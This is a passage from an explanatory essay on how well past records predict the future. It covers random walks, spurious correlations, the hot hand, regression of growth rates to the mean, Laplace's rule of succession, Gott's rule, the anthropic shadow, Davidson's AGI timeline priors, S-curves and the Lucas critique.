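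Some forecasts work beyond two weeks because they predict things that change slowly. In *AIFS-SUBS*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) describe an AI model that forecasts two to six weeks ahead. They score weekly averages, since daily weather varies too much at that range, and they attribute the remaining skill to slow patterns in the tropics and stratosphere, sea temperatures and the state of the land. In a real-time competition from August 2025 to February 2026, a version of the model beat climatology over most of the globe at week three. In *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model*, Patel, Arcomano and colleagues (2024) report that forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, stay skillful for three to seven months. For the start of the Indian monsoon, *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026)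 finds that most models beat climatology up to 15 days ahead, but that most are close to it or worse at 16 to 30 days.

Atmospheric projections can hold for hours, days or months, depending on what is projected. Whether the past predicts the future therefore has no useful answer until someone names the quantity and the lead time. Climatology works for longest because it doesn't use today's conditions, but it still relies on the climate staying the same. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues note that their 30-year average includes some drift in the climate, especially for temperature. Over several decades, a forecast has to predict that drift, which the old average can't do.

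A record also contains more tests of short-range forecasts than of long-range ones, so it is better evidence for the short range. WeatherBench could check five-day forecasts many times within two years. The 150 years of steady US growth contain 149 comparisons between one year and the next, but only one between a 75-year period and the 75 years that followed, so that record is much better evidence about growth next year than about growth in 2100.

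## What can the past tell us about a random process?

Today's temperature helps a forecaster because its departure from the seasonal average takes several days to fade. Coin tosses and random walks are simpler. A coin toss has no effect on later tosses, while each step of a random walk shifts every later position by its full amount.

### Seventy heads in a hundred tosses

Tosses are independent if the result of one doesn't change the probabilities for any other. Suppose someone knows that a coin is fair and gets 70 heads in 100 tosses. The probability of heads on the next toss is still 50 percent. The record doesn't help them predict that toss, because it is evidence only about the coin's bias, which they already know.

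If they don't know the bias, the same 100 tosses are very informative. A fair coin gives 70 or more heads only about once in 25,000 such series. Someone who starts by assuming every bias is equally likely can apply Laplace's rule, as in the urn example, and put the probability of heads on the next toss at (70 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 70 percent. They should still be unsure of the bias, which has a 95 percent chance of lying between roughly 60 and 78 percent.

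Real coins are mostly close to fair, though, and a forecaster who knows this should take it into account. Suppose that 999 coins in 1,000 are fair and one lands heads 70 percent of the time. A record of 70 heads in 100 tosses is 0.7^70 × 0.3^30 / 0.5^100, or about 3,700, times as probable with the biased coin as with a fair one. The odds that the coin is biased therefore rise from 1 to 999 to about 3.7 to 1, and the probability of heads on the next toss is about 66 percent. If only one coin in a million is biased, the coin is still almost certainly fair and the probability of heads is about 50 percent. Seven heads in ten tosses would multiply the odds by only 2.3, so a short record should hardly change a firm initial opinion.

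These calculations use only the number of heads. If the tosses are independent, their order is irrelevant, and a run of heads at the end means no more than the same heads scattered through the series. Many people feel that tails is "due" after such a run, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. The proportion of heads from a fair coin does approach one half in the long run, but tails don't have to catch up for that to happen. If a fair coin has given 70 heads in 100 tosses, the next 100 will give 50 on average, for a total of 120 in 200, or 60 percent. After 10,000 further tosses instead of 100, the expected proportion is 50.2 percent. Heads are still 40 ahead on average, but 40 is small compared with the total number of tosses.

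Psychologists think people commit the gambler's fallacy because they expect even a short stretch of a random series to look like the whole. Short stretches often look different because they contain streaks. In 100 tosses, there is about an 80 percent chance that a fair coin will land on the same side at least six times in a row.

### Adding up the steps

If a running score goes up by one for heads and down by one for tails, and the coin is fair, the score is a random walk. After 70 heads and 30 tails the score is 40, and 40 is also the best forecast for any later time, because future tosses change the score by zero on average. A persistence forecast is therefore ideal for the score, even though the record is useless for predicting the next toss.

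The error of this forecast is the sum of the steps taken since it was made. The variances of independent steps add up, so if each step has variance *s*², the error after *h* steps has variance *hs*² and a typical size of *s*√*h*. A forecast 100 steps ahead is typically wrong by ten times as much as a forecast one step ahead. The typical error keeps growing as the forecast reaches further ahead, whereas persistence errors for the weather level off after a week or two.

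A random walk may also have a drift, meaning that its steps average some number *d* instead of zero. Some researchers model the cost of technologies this way. The best forecast for *h* steps ahead is then the latest value plus *hd*, but the forecaster has to estimate *d*. If the steps have a standard deviation of *s*, luck alone moves the walk by about *s*√*n* over *n* steps, which looks like a drift of *s*/√*n* per step. The true drift is at least twice that size only when *n* is at least 4*s*²/*d*². If yearly changes have a standard deviation of 10 percent and the true drift is 2 percent a year, the forecaster needs 100 years of data. With a shorter record, forecasters can easily miss a real trend or mistake luck for one.

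### Correlations that mean nothing

Unrelated series that accumulate like this often seem to move together. In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, the statistician Udny Yule (1926) compared the share of marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. The usual test put the odds against such a figure arising by chance at many millions to one, but it assumes that each year's value is independent of the others. The share of church marriages fell for years on end, so the 46 yearly values contained far less information than 46 independent ones would have.

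Yule then tried series that he knew to be unrelated. For one set, he drew numbered counters from a bag and recorded the running total after each draw. Correlations between pairs of these ten-value series had a standard deviation of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for series of numbers he had not added up. He also tried smoother series, in which each change tended to resemble the one before. More than a third of the correlations between these smoother series were above 0.9 or below −0.9.

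Economists kept mistaking chance correlations between time series for real relationships. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long. A standard test should have found a relationship in about 5 pairs, but it found one in roughly three quarters of them. When they used five unrelated walks to explain a sixth, the test wrongly found a relationship 96 percent of the time. Using the changes in each series instead of its levels lowered the error rate to between 2 and 10 percent. They also cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and one kind of spending for 1947 to 1962, which explained 99 percent of the variation in levels but none of the variation in changes.

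A longer record does not stop unrelated random walks from appearing correlated. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, simulated pairs of walks 10,000 steps long, and the middle 95 percent of their correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. A longer walk has longer swings, so it resembles a short one drawn on a larger scale. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, found the same problem with distance correlation, which also detects nonlinear relationships. It averaged about 0.5 for unrelated walks whether they had 50 steps or 5,000. When calculated on the individual steps instead, it fell from 0.24 to 0.025 over the same range.

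Zhu and Xie also examined a popular safeguard, the permutation test. The analyst shuffles one series many times and checks how often the shuffled data give a correlation as high as the real one. They proved that with long random walks, this test almost always reports a relationship where there is none. Shuffling destroys the slow swings that produced the correlation, so the test compares a random walk with data that no longer behave like one.

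### The hot hand

People can also be too quick to dismiss a pattern as chance. Basketball players and fans have long believed in the "hot hand", that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this in 1985 with 26 players from Cornell University's teams. Most took 100 shots from a distance where they were expected to make about half. On average they made 49 percent after three or more hits in a row and 45 percent after three or more misses, a gap that chance could easily explain. The psychologists called the belief a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion", and it became a textbook example.

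Decades later, *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) showed that this comparison is biased against finding a hot hand. Its simplest example is a fair coin tossed three times. For each possible sequence, we calculate the proportion of heads among the tosses that come right after a head.

| Sequence | Tosses right after a head | Proportion of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
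| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The six proportions add up to 2½, so their average is 5/12, although most people expect 1/2. Four of the eight tosses in the middle column are heads, as expected from a fair coin. The average is low because it gives every sequence the same weight, so HHH, which contributes two heads to that column, counts no more than THT, which contributes one tail.

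The 1985 study averaged players' percentages in the same way. A player with a constant 50 percent chance of hitting each of 100 shots can be expected to shoot 8 percentage points lower after three hits than after three misses. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this bias player by player, the average advantage after three hits grew from 3 points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. Of the 25 players they could compare, 19 shot better after hits. By comparison, the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 points better than the median one.

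Permutation tests confirmed the result. These tests fail for random walks, but they work for basketball because a steady shooter's hits and misses are equally likely to come in any order, so shuffling them gives a fair picture of what luck would produce.

Researchers still argue about the hot hand. Miller and Sanjurjo (2024), in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, concede that the reversal rested largely on one statistic and on a data set too small for testing individual players, and they extend the analysis to four controlled experiments. Ritzwoller and Romano (2022), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, reapplied permutation tests and stress how uncertain the evidence remains. Simonsohn (2020), in *The Hot-Hand Artifact for Dummies & Behavioral Scientists*, calls the correction brilliant but still believes in the fallacy. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Explaining to Gilovich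 about the hot hand* (2015), argues that fans greatly overrate the effect and that people see streaks even in random sequences. Streaks are hard to find in real games, perhaps partly because defenders guard a hot player more closely.

Some players probably do get hot, but by less than fans think. The 1985 result was weak evidence against this because the study could easily have missed a real effect. Some of its other tests had a similar weakness, because they looked at whether one hit made another more likely, and a single hit is very little evidence of whether a player is hot.

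### Exchange rates

In the 1970s, economists had several models of exchange rates that fitted past data reasonably well. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested whether these models could also forecast. It used monthly data from March 1973 to June 1981 and made forecasts from November 1976 onward, re-estimating each model every month with only the data available by then. The three main models used money supplies, incomes, interest rates and, in some versions, inflation and trade balances. Meese and Rogoff gave the models the actual future values of these variables, an advantage that real forecasters don't have.

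The models rarely beat the forecast that the exchange rate would stay where it was. Adding a drift to that forecast, estimated from the average past change, improved it slightly for the pound but made it much worse for the yen. A companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), took the models' coefficients from economic theory instead of estimating them, and found only sporadic improvement, even for forecasts more than a year ahead. A follow-up, *Was It Real?* (1985), found that the models did somewhat less badly in a later period.

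The no-change forecast beat the others but was still inaccurate. The table gives its root-mean-square errors, roughly in percent. The last column is the one-month error multiplied by √12, the factor by which the error should grow over a year if monthly changes are independent.

| Exchange rate | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | Expected at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 3.2 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
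| Dollar/yen | 3.7 | 11.6 | 18.3 | 12.8 |
| Dollar/pound | 2.6 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| Dollar against a group of currencies | 2.0 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

All four errors grew faster than they would in a pure random walk, most of all for the yen. This may mean that a change in one direction tended to be followed by another in the same direction. But the forecasts cover less than five years, so they contain at most four separate twelve-month periods, and one long slide in the dollar could have produced the whole excess. Meese and Rogoff doubted that exchange rates follow a random walk exactly. A forecaster can still do better by assuming they do, because estimating a small departure from a random walk adds errors.

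### Growth that does not last

A country's income is like a running score, since each year's growth adds to what earlier years built up, but its growth rate need not persist. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared growth in income per person from one decade to the next for up to 142 countries. From the 1950s to the 2000s, the correlation between consecutive decades ranged from 0.24 to 0.36. Growth rates in the 1990s explained less than 6 percent of the variation between countries' growth rates in the 2000s. With two decades in between, the correlation was close to zero or slightly positive.

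These figures show regression to the mean. Countries that grow fastest in a given decade usually owe part of their growth to temporary conditions, such as a commodity boom or a recovery from war, which on average are less favorable in the next decade. Regression to the mean requires only that luck be ordinary the next time. It is easy to confuse with the gambler's fallacy, which is the expectation that bad luck will follow good luck and cancel it.

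Pritchett and Summers put the historical average growth rate at 2 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and suggest carrying about 0.3 of a country's departure from that average into the next decade's forecast. A country that grew at 10 percent would then get a forecast of 2 + 0.3 × 8, or 4.4 percent, for the next decade and 2.7 percent for the one after. For the weather, persistence beat the average only when the autocorrelation was above one half. Since 0.3 is below one half, forecasting that every country will keep its growth rate for another decade is worse than forecasting the average for all of them.

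China's output was about $8.9 trillion in 2013. Continued growth at its recent rate of roughly 10 percent would have brought it to $60 trillion by 2033, while the two lower rates, with a constant population, would have brought it to only about $18 trillion. Pritchett and Summers wanted forecasters to consider a much wider range of outcomes, though they didn't think a sharp slowdown was inevitable. They recalled that Paul Samuelson wrote in his textbook in 1961 that the Soviet Union had a substantial chance of overtaking the US economy by the 1980s.

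The evidence that countries' growth rates regress toward the average is less informative about the United States, whose growth of about 2 percent is already at the average. Because this evidence compares countries with one another, it also doesn't rule out AI raising growth everywhere. The average would then rise, and countries could keep regressing toward it as before.

### Telling the cases apart

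How a forecaster should use the latest value depends on whether departures from an average vanish at once, fade or last permanently. One test is to compare each change with the next. If departures shrink by a constant factor *r* at each step, a rise makes a fall at the next step slightly more likely, and successive changes have a correlation of −(1 − *r*)/2. Another test is to measure the typical change over longer spans, which the last two columns below give as a multiple of the typical one-step change.

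| Process | Correlation of successive changes | Over 10 steps | Over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent values | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Departures fade, *r* = 0.8 | −0.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Departures fade, *r* = 0.95 | −0.025 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Random walk | 0 | 3.2 | 10.0 |

Independent values are easy to recognize, but slowly fading departures are much harder to tell from a random walk. A correlation estimated from *n* steps has a standard error of about 1/√*n*, so it takes around 400 steps to distinguish −0.1 from zero and around 6,400 to distinguish −0.025. The other test is decisive over 100 steps, where the figure is 4.5 for fading departures and 10 for a random walk. Over ten years, the figures are 2.8 and 3.2, and a 30-year record contains only three separate ten-year spans with which to tell them apart. Granger and Newbold make a similar point about series of some twenty values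 in which each value is close to its neighbors. One more value adds very little information to such a series, because the forecaster could nearly have guessed it.

Two random processes can give very different forecasts even when the data can't distinguish between them. Suppose a quantity is 10 units above its 30-year average. If departures from the average shrink by 5 percent a year, the best forecast for 20 years ahead is 3.6 units above the average. If the quantity follows a random walk, the best forecast is that it will still be 10 units above. Thirty yearly values are rarely enough to tell which process is the right one.

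## How much does a long unbroken record prove?

Some events have never happened, such as a major technology causing lasting mass unemployment. The observed frequency of such an event is zero, so a forecaster who projected that frequency forward would call the event impossible, whether the record covered three years or three hundred. Laplace's rule, which gave 101/102 for the urn of white balls, instead gives the event a probability that shrinks as the record grows but never reaches zero.

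### Where Laplace's rule comes from

Suppose every trial has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. We can represent *p* as the distance from the left end of a line of length 1 to a mark placed at random on it. For each trial, we drop a point at random on the line. The trial succeeds if the point lands to the left of the mark, which happens with probability *p*.

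After *n* trials, the mark and the points divide the line into *n* + 2 gaps. The mark and the points all fell at random, so the next point is equally likely to land in any of these gaps. If *s* trials succeeded, then *s* + 1 of the gaps lie to the left of the mark. The chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

If an event has not happened in any of *n* trials, its chance of happening on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). Its chance of happening at least once in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

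Laplace applied the rule to sunrises. Norton recounts that he counted back 5,000 years and expressed the result as a bet, at about 1.8 million to one, that the sun would rise the next day. The rule is meant for people who know only the count, and Laplace added that the odds are far better for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

Laplace's rule also assumes that the chance never changes and that any chance is as likely as any other before the first trial. The second assumption implies, oddly, that the event has a one-half chance of happening on the first trial and is certain to happen eventually, however long the record without it. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses the biologist's alternative, which allows for events that never happen. We can get his result by giving a prior of one half to "this cannot happen" and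 spreading the other half evenly over the possible values of *p*. After *n* trials without the event, its chance on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2)². After five such trials, Laplace's rule gives 1/7 and Haldane's gives 1/49, and we can't learn from the record which prior to start from.

### What counts as a trial

Before using either rule, a forecaster must decide what to count. The table applies Laplace's rule to the claim that technology does not cause lasting mass unemployment. The counts are illustrative, since historians could list more than five major technologies or start the record at another date.

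| What counts as a trial | Trials so far | Forecast for | Chance of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major technology | 5 | The next technology | 14% |
| A decade | 25 | The next decade | 3.7% |
| A year | 250 | The next 10 years | 3.8% |
| A month | 3,000 | The next 120 months | 3.8% |

Dividing the same 250 years into decades, years or months barely changes the estimated chance that the record will break in the next ten years, but counting technologies instead of time makes it almost four times as high. The difference comes mainly from how much technological change is assumed for those ten years. Five technologies in 250 years is one every 50 years, so if each technology is one trial, an ordinary decade contains a fifth of a trial, and the rule gives about 3 percent. It gives 14 percent only if the next decade brings the full effect of a major technology. People who cite the long record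 of years therefore assume that the coming years will be like the earlier ones, which is what the two sides disagree about.

The yearly count also overstates the evidence, because neighboring years are too alike to be 250 independent tests.

### The rule of three

Medical researchers often ask how large the risk of an event could be when nobody has yet seen it. If the chance per trial is *p*, the probability of *n* trials without the event is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This equals 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so researchers use 3/*n* as an upper limit with 95 percent confidence, a method called the rule of three. If none of the 300 patients in a drug trial suffers liver failure, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 100.

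*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. With five technologies, 3/*n* gives 60 percent, while the exact limit is 45 percent. Either way, five cases rule out very little. For 250 years, the limit is 1.2 percent a year, or about 11 percent over ten years, compared with the 4 percent from Laplace's rule.

The guide also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for the harm and for how long. The limit is easy to misuse as an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance has drug companies use the limit to classify the frequency of side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale, which can make rare side effects look more common than they are.

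### Predicting how long something will last from its age

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that needs no trials. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95 percent chance that you are in the middle 95 percent of it. In that case, it has completed between 1/40 and 39/40 of its duration, so it will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. More generally, the chance that it will last at least another *Y* times its present age is 1/(1 + *Y*).

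Gott thought of this rule at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. Ord (2023) reports in *The Lindy Effect* that Gott predicted with 50 percent confidence that it would stand for another 2.66 to 24 years, which is a third of its age to three times its age. It fell 20 years later. For a record of 250 years, the rule gives a 10/260 chance, or 3.8 percent, of a break in the next ten years. Laplace's rule approaches the same figure as the trials get shorter. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) modifies Laplace's rule for events that can happen at any time, and the modified rule matches Gott's for an event that has never happened.

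Gott tested his rule on the 44 plays running on and off Broadway when his paper appeared in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within their 95 percent intervals. About 94 percent of the reigns of 313 world leaders also ended within theirs. But the intervals are so wide that this is a weak test. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves points out that the interval for the musical *Cats* ran from 100 more days to 415 more years. For the 250-year record, it runs from about 6 more years to 9,750.

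Caves has a more basic objection, which he repeated in a 2008 paper with a nearly identical title. He argues that Gott's reasoning holds for something whose age you don't know, but once you learn the age, the forecast depends on how long things of that kind usually last. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his department, six of them over ten years old. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of living to twice its current age. Caves offered Gott $1,000 bets at two to one that none of the six would live that long. Gott declined, saying, "I don't do bets," and argued that his rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by 2008.

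Caves concludes that Gott's rule is reasonable only if nothing is known about the relevant time scales. His example is the Chicago Cubs, a baseball team that in 2008 had not won the World Series for 100 years (they won in 2016). Under the rule, they had about an even chance of failing for another 99 years. If all 30 major-league teams had an equal chance of winning each year, the probability of that would be 3.5 percent. The century of failure was not strong evidence of more to come, because teams often change their players, managers and owners.

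### The Lindy effect

The longer some kinds of things have lasted, the longer they are likely to continue. People call this the Lindy effect, after a New York delicatessen. The writer Nassim Taleb, for example, would expect a book that has been in print for 40 years to stay in print for another 40. He attributes the effect to things that grow stronger under stress.

Ord shows that long survival can predict further survival even if nothing grows stronger with age. Suppose half of all new companies have a 10 percent chance of failing each year, the other half have a 1 percent chance, and these risks never change. The average risk for a new company is 5.5 percent. After 30 years, 74 percent of the sturdy companies survive but only 4 percent of the fragile ones, so the average risk among the survivors is about 1.5 percent. Someone who didn't know a company's type would be right to expect an old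 one to have more years left than a new one, although no company has become safer.

*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) reports a strong Lindy effect in Wikipedia. In all six groups of content studied, an item's risk of being replaced fell with age. In the fitted curves, an item ten times as old as another in the same group had between a seventh and a quarter of the younger item's risk. The effect was strongest for the material that changed most often, perhaps because editors had already removed whatever was easy to challenge.

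The Lindy effect is far from universal. A person's risk of death rises roughly exponentially in later life, which outweighs any reassurance from having survived so far. If we predicted, once for every year of everyone's life, that the person would live as long again as they already had, half the predictions would still be too high and half too low. Ord therefore calls the estimate well calibrated. But it is badly inaccurate, since it gives a five-year-old another five years and an 80-year-old another 80.

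A pattern that has lasted 250 years has probably survived many disturbances, which is a good reason to expect it to survive similar ones, but not new kinds. Russell's chicken was fed through every change of weather and season, but none of those changes resembled the farmer's decision to kill it.

### A forecast of human-level AI

The same methods apply to something people are trying to bring about. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked how likely researchers were to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Researchers founded the field in 1956, so he counted 64 years of failure. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20 percent chance within the next 16 years.

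Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent in the first ten. He replaced it with a more general rule. If the chance on the first trial is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the chance on the next trial is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*),

where a larger *v* means more confidence in the first estimate. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. Davidson kept *v* at about 1 and chose *N* by looking at other difficult projects. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years, and allowed for having picked successes. He also considered notable mathematical conjectures, which people had solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. (AI has since solved several famous old problems, so even that rate may be out of date.) His best guess for the first-year chance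 of AGI was 1/300, and he considered anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable.

With *N* at 300, the 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who already expected the work to take centuries learns little from several decades without success. The starting date also matters less. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI by 2036 ranges from 7 percent if research began in 1800 to 43 percent if it began in 2000. With *N* at 300, the chance is 4.2 percent for a start in 1956 and 4.8 percent for one in 2000.

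What counts as a trial makes more difference. Besides calendar years, Davidson counted as a trial each 1 percent increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and each 1 percent increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both were growing fast, so he expected many of these trials by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
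| 1% more research work in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He gave each of the three definitions a weight of 30 percent and put the remaining 10 percent on AGI being impossible. After adjusting these weights for the failure to build AGI so far, he estimated about an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

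A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, calls the method useless because "first trial" has no clear meaning for a research project. Davidson answers that the trials are a convenience and that the important part is how the method spreads probability over the total effort needed. He also tested models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. These gave much lower chances of AGI at first, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of the original method's.

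The result now looks too low, mainly because the method counts only whether AGI exists. A year in which AI models learn to do hours of skilled work is as much a failure as a year with no progress. Adding the six years since 2020 as failures lowers the calendar version's estimate from 4.2 percent to 2.6 percent for the ten years that remain. Davidson listed ignoring partial progress as a weakness of the method, though in 2021 he thought it made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems were then nowhere near AGI.

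Davidson's assumptions about computing power are also out of date. His cautious case assumes that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, and his aggressive case assumes $100 billion. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million. With Davidson's central settings and a 1956 start, the cautious case gives a 7 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and the aggressive case gives 13 percent. Faster spending raises the forecast, but each increase that has not produced AGI also counts as another failure, which lowers it. An estimate of 8 percent was a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about current AI, but forecasters today know a great deal about it.

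### Records that someone had to survive to read

The historical record cannot include human extinction, because nobody would be left to study it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who rely on the record will therefore underestimate the risk of catastrophes. Suppose a planet has a 50 percent chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a million years, and its inhabitants have a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Of 200 such planets, 100 have an eruption, and the inhabitants survive on 10 of those. That leaves 110 inhabited planets, of which only 10, or 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 50 percent, is 5.5 times as high.

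If an event would kill everyone, any living observer will find that it has never happened, however likely it was. Physicists once argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon even harder for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and his coauthors object that nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) avoid this problem by considering when the Earth formed. If disasters that destroy planets were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that such disasters strike less than once in a billion years.

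Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival is itself evidence of low risk. Suppose a planet's inhabitants have survived 11 periods, including one eruption that they had a 10 percent chance of surviving. The chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11. Among planets whose inhabitants survived, a record with one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is 1/2. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1/11. Together, the evidence favors 1/11 by about 72 to 1, exactly as it would if eruptions were harmless. The 5.5-fold correction uses only the eruption record among survivors and omits the evidence from survival itself.

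Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. Unlike the people on Earth, she could have survived to see everyone there die. But she and they have the same record of eruptions, and he sees no reason why they should draw different conclusions from it.

This argument depends on treating one's own survival as ordinary evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom treat it as a condition that any observer must meet, and philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Thomas's view seems better for a planet whose inhabitants know how long it has lasted. On that view, the survival of *Homo sapiens* for about 200,000 years is evidence against frequent natural extinction events, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 67,000 on the annual risk of natural extinction.

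That limit applies to dangers that people faced throughout those 200,000 years, such as asteroids and volcanoes, but not to much newer ones. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, so the record of surviving them is about 80 years long. For highly capable AI, the record is only a few years long.

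## What makes a regularity stop, and can it be seen in advance?

Laplace's rule gives a probability that a long record will break, but it doesn't identify what might break it. To work that out, a forecaster has to know how patterns end. Growth may reach a limit, people may change their behavior once they notice the pattern, conditions may move outside the range the data covered, or a new cause may appear. Any of these can cause a structural break, a lasting change in the process that generates the data, after which old estimates are misleading.

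### Growth toward a ceiling

Growth toward a ceiling often follows an S-curve, which is slow at first, then steep, then slow again. In the most common version, the logistic curve, a quantity *y* with a ceiling *K* grows at the rate

*r*(1 − *y*/*K*).

While *y* is a small fraction of *K*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The table compares a quantity that doubles every year with two that start out almost the same but have ceilings.

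| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

In year three, the quantity with a ceiling of 100 is less than 7 percent below the exponential, and ordinary measurement error could hide the gap. By year five it has reached a quarter of its ceiling and the gap is 24 percent. A forecaster who saw 7.5 in year three and expected it to keep doubling every year would predict 240 for year eight, more than three times the true figure.

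When growth is fast, even a rough estimate of the ceiling gives a useful date for the slowdown. Raising the ceiling from 100 to 1,000 postpones the halfway point by only 3.3 years, because that is how long a tenfold increase takes at this rate. The ceiling is obvious for an AI benchmark scored out of 100 percent, but for most trends somebody has to work it out.

Shipbuilders seem to have hit a limit in the 1860s. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the largest British warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, on a curve that would have reached infinite size late in that decade. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel then built the *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any before it. Its owners never filled the holds and ran it at a loss for years, and when it hit a rock, no American dry dock was big enough to repair it. By many measures,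 nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The limit came from demand and harbors, which a forecaster could have investigated at the time, though a chart of ship sizes would not have shown it.

### People who respond to the pattern

In the 1960s, many economists believed that governments could permanently lower unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation. They relied on the Phillips curve, which showed that inflation had been higher when unemployment was lower. *What did Lucas and Sargent mean* (2015) quotes the economists Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent recalling that the leading models of 1970 predicted unemployment below 4 percent if inflation stayed at 4 percent.

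Instead, inflation and unemployment rose together. According to Bryan's *The Great Inflation*, US inflation was about 1 percent and unemployment 5 percent in 1964. Ten years later, inflation was over 12 percent and unemployment above 7 percent. In mid-1980 prices were rising at about 14.5 percent a year, and more than 7.5 percent of the workforce was unemployed. Lucas and Sargent's verdict was "econometric failure on a grand scale," as quoted in Cochrane's *Lucas and Sargent revisited* (2014).

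Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, had shown how such a relationship can be real and still fail when a government tries to use it. Sellers see the price of their own product rise, but they can't tell at first whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. They produce more in case demand has grown. Output therefore responds only to the inflation they did not expect:

output above trend = *a* × (inflation − expected inflation).

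Suppose *a* is 0.5 and everyone expects inflation of 2 percent. Output is half a percent below trend in years when inflation is 1 percent, on trend when it is 2 percent and half a percent above trend when it is 3 percent. An economist who extends this pattern predicts that 6 percent inflation will raise output 2 percent above trend. It does so until sellers come to expect 6 percent, and then output returns to trend. To get the same gain again, the government would need inflation of 10 percent.

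The slope *a* can also change, because it depends on how much of a price rise sellers attribute to demand for their own product. If prices in general vary as much as relative prices do, sellers should attribute half of an unexpected rise to their own product. If general prices become three times as volatile, with nine times the variance, they should attribute only a tenth. A government that exploits the relationship erratically makes general prices more volatile and so weakens the relationship.

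This argument, now called the Lucas critique, applies to any relationship that depends on what people expect. It matters less for short-term forecasts. Lucas noted that the models had roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation and forecasters kept them on track by adjusting them as errors appeared.

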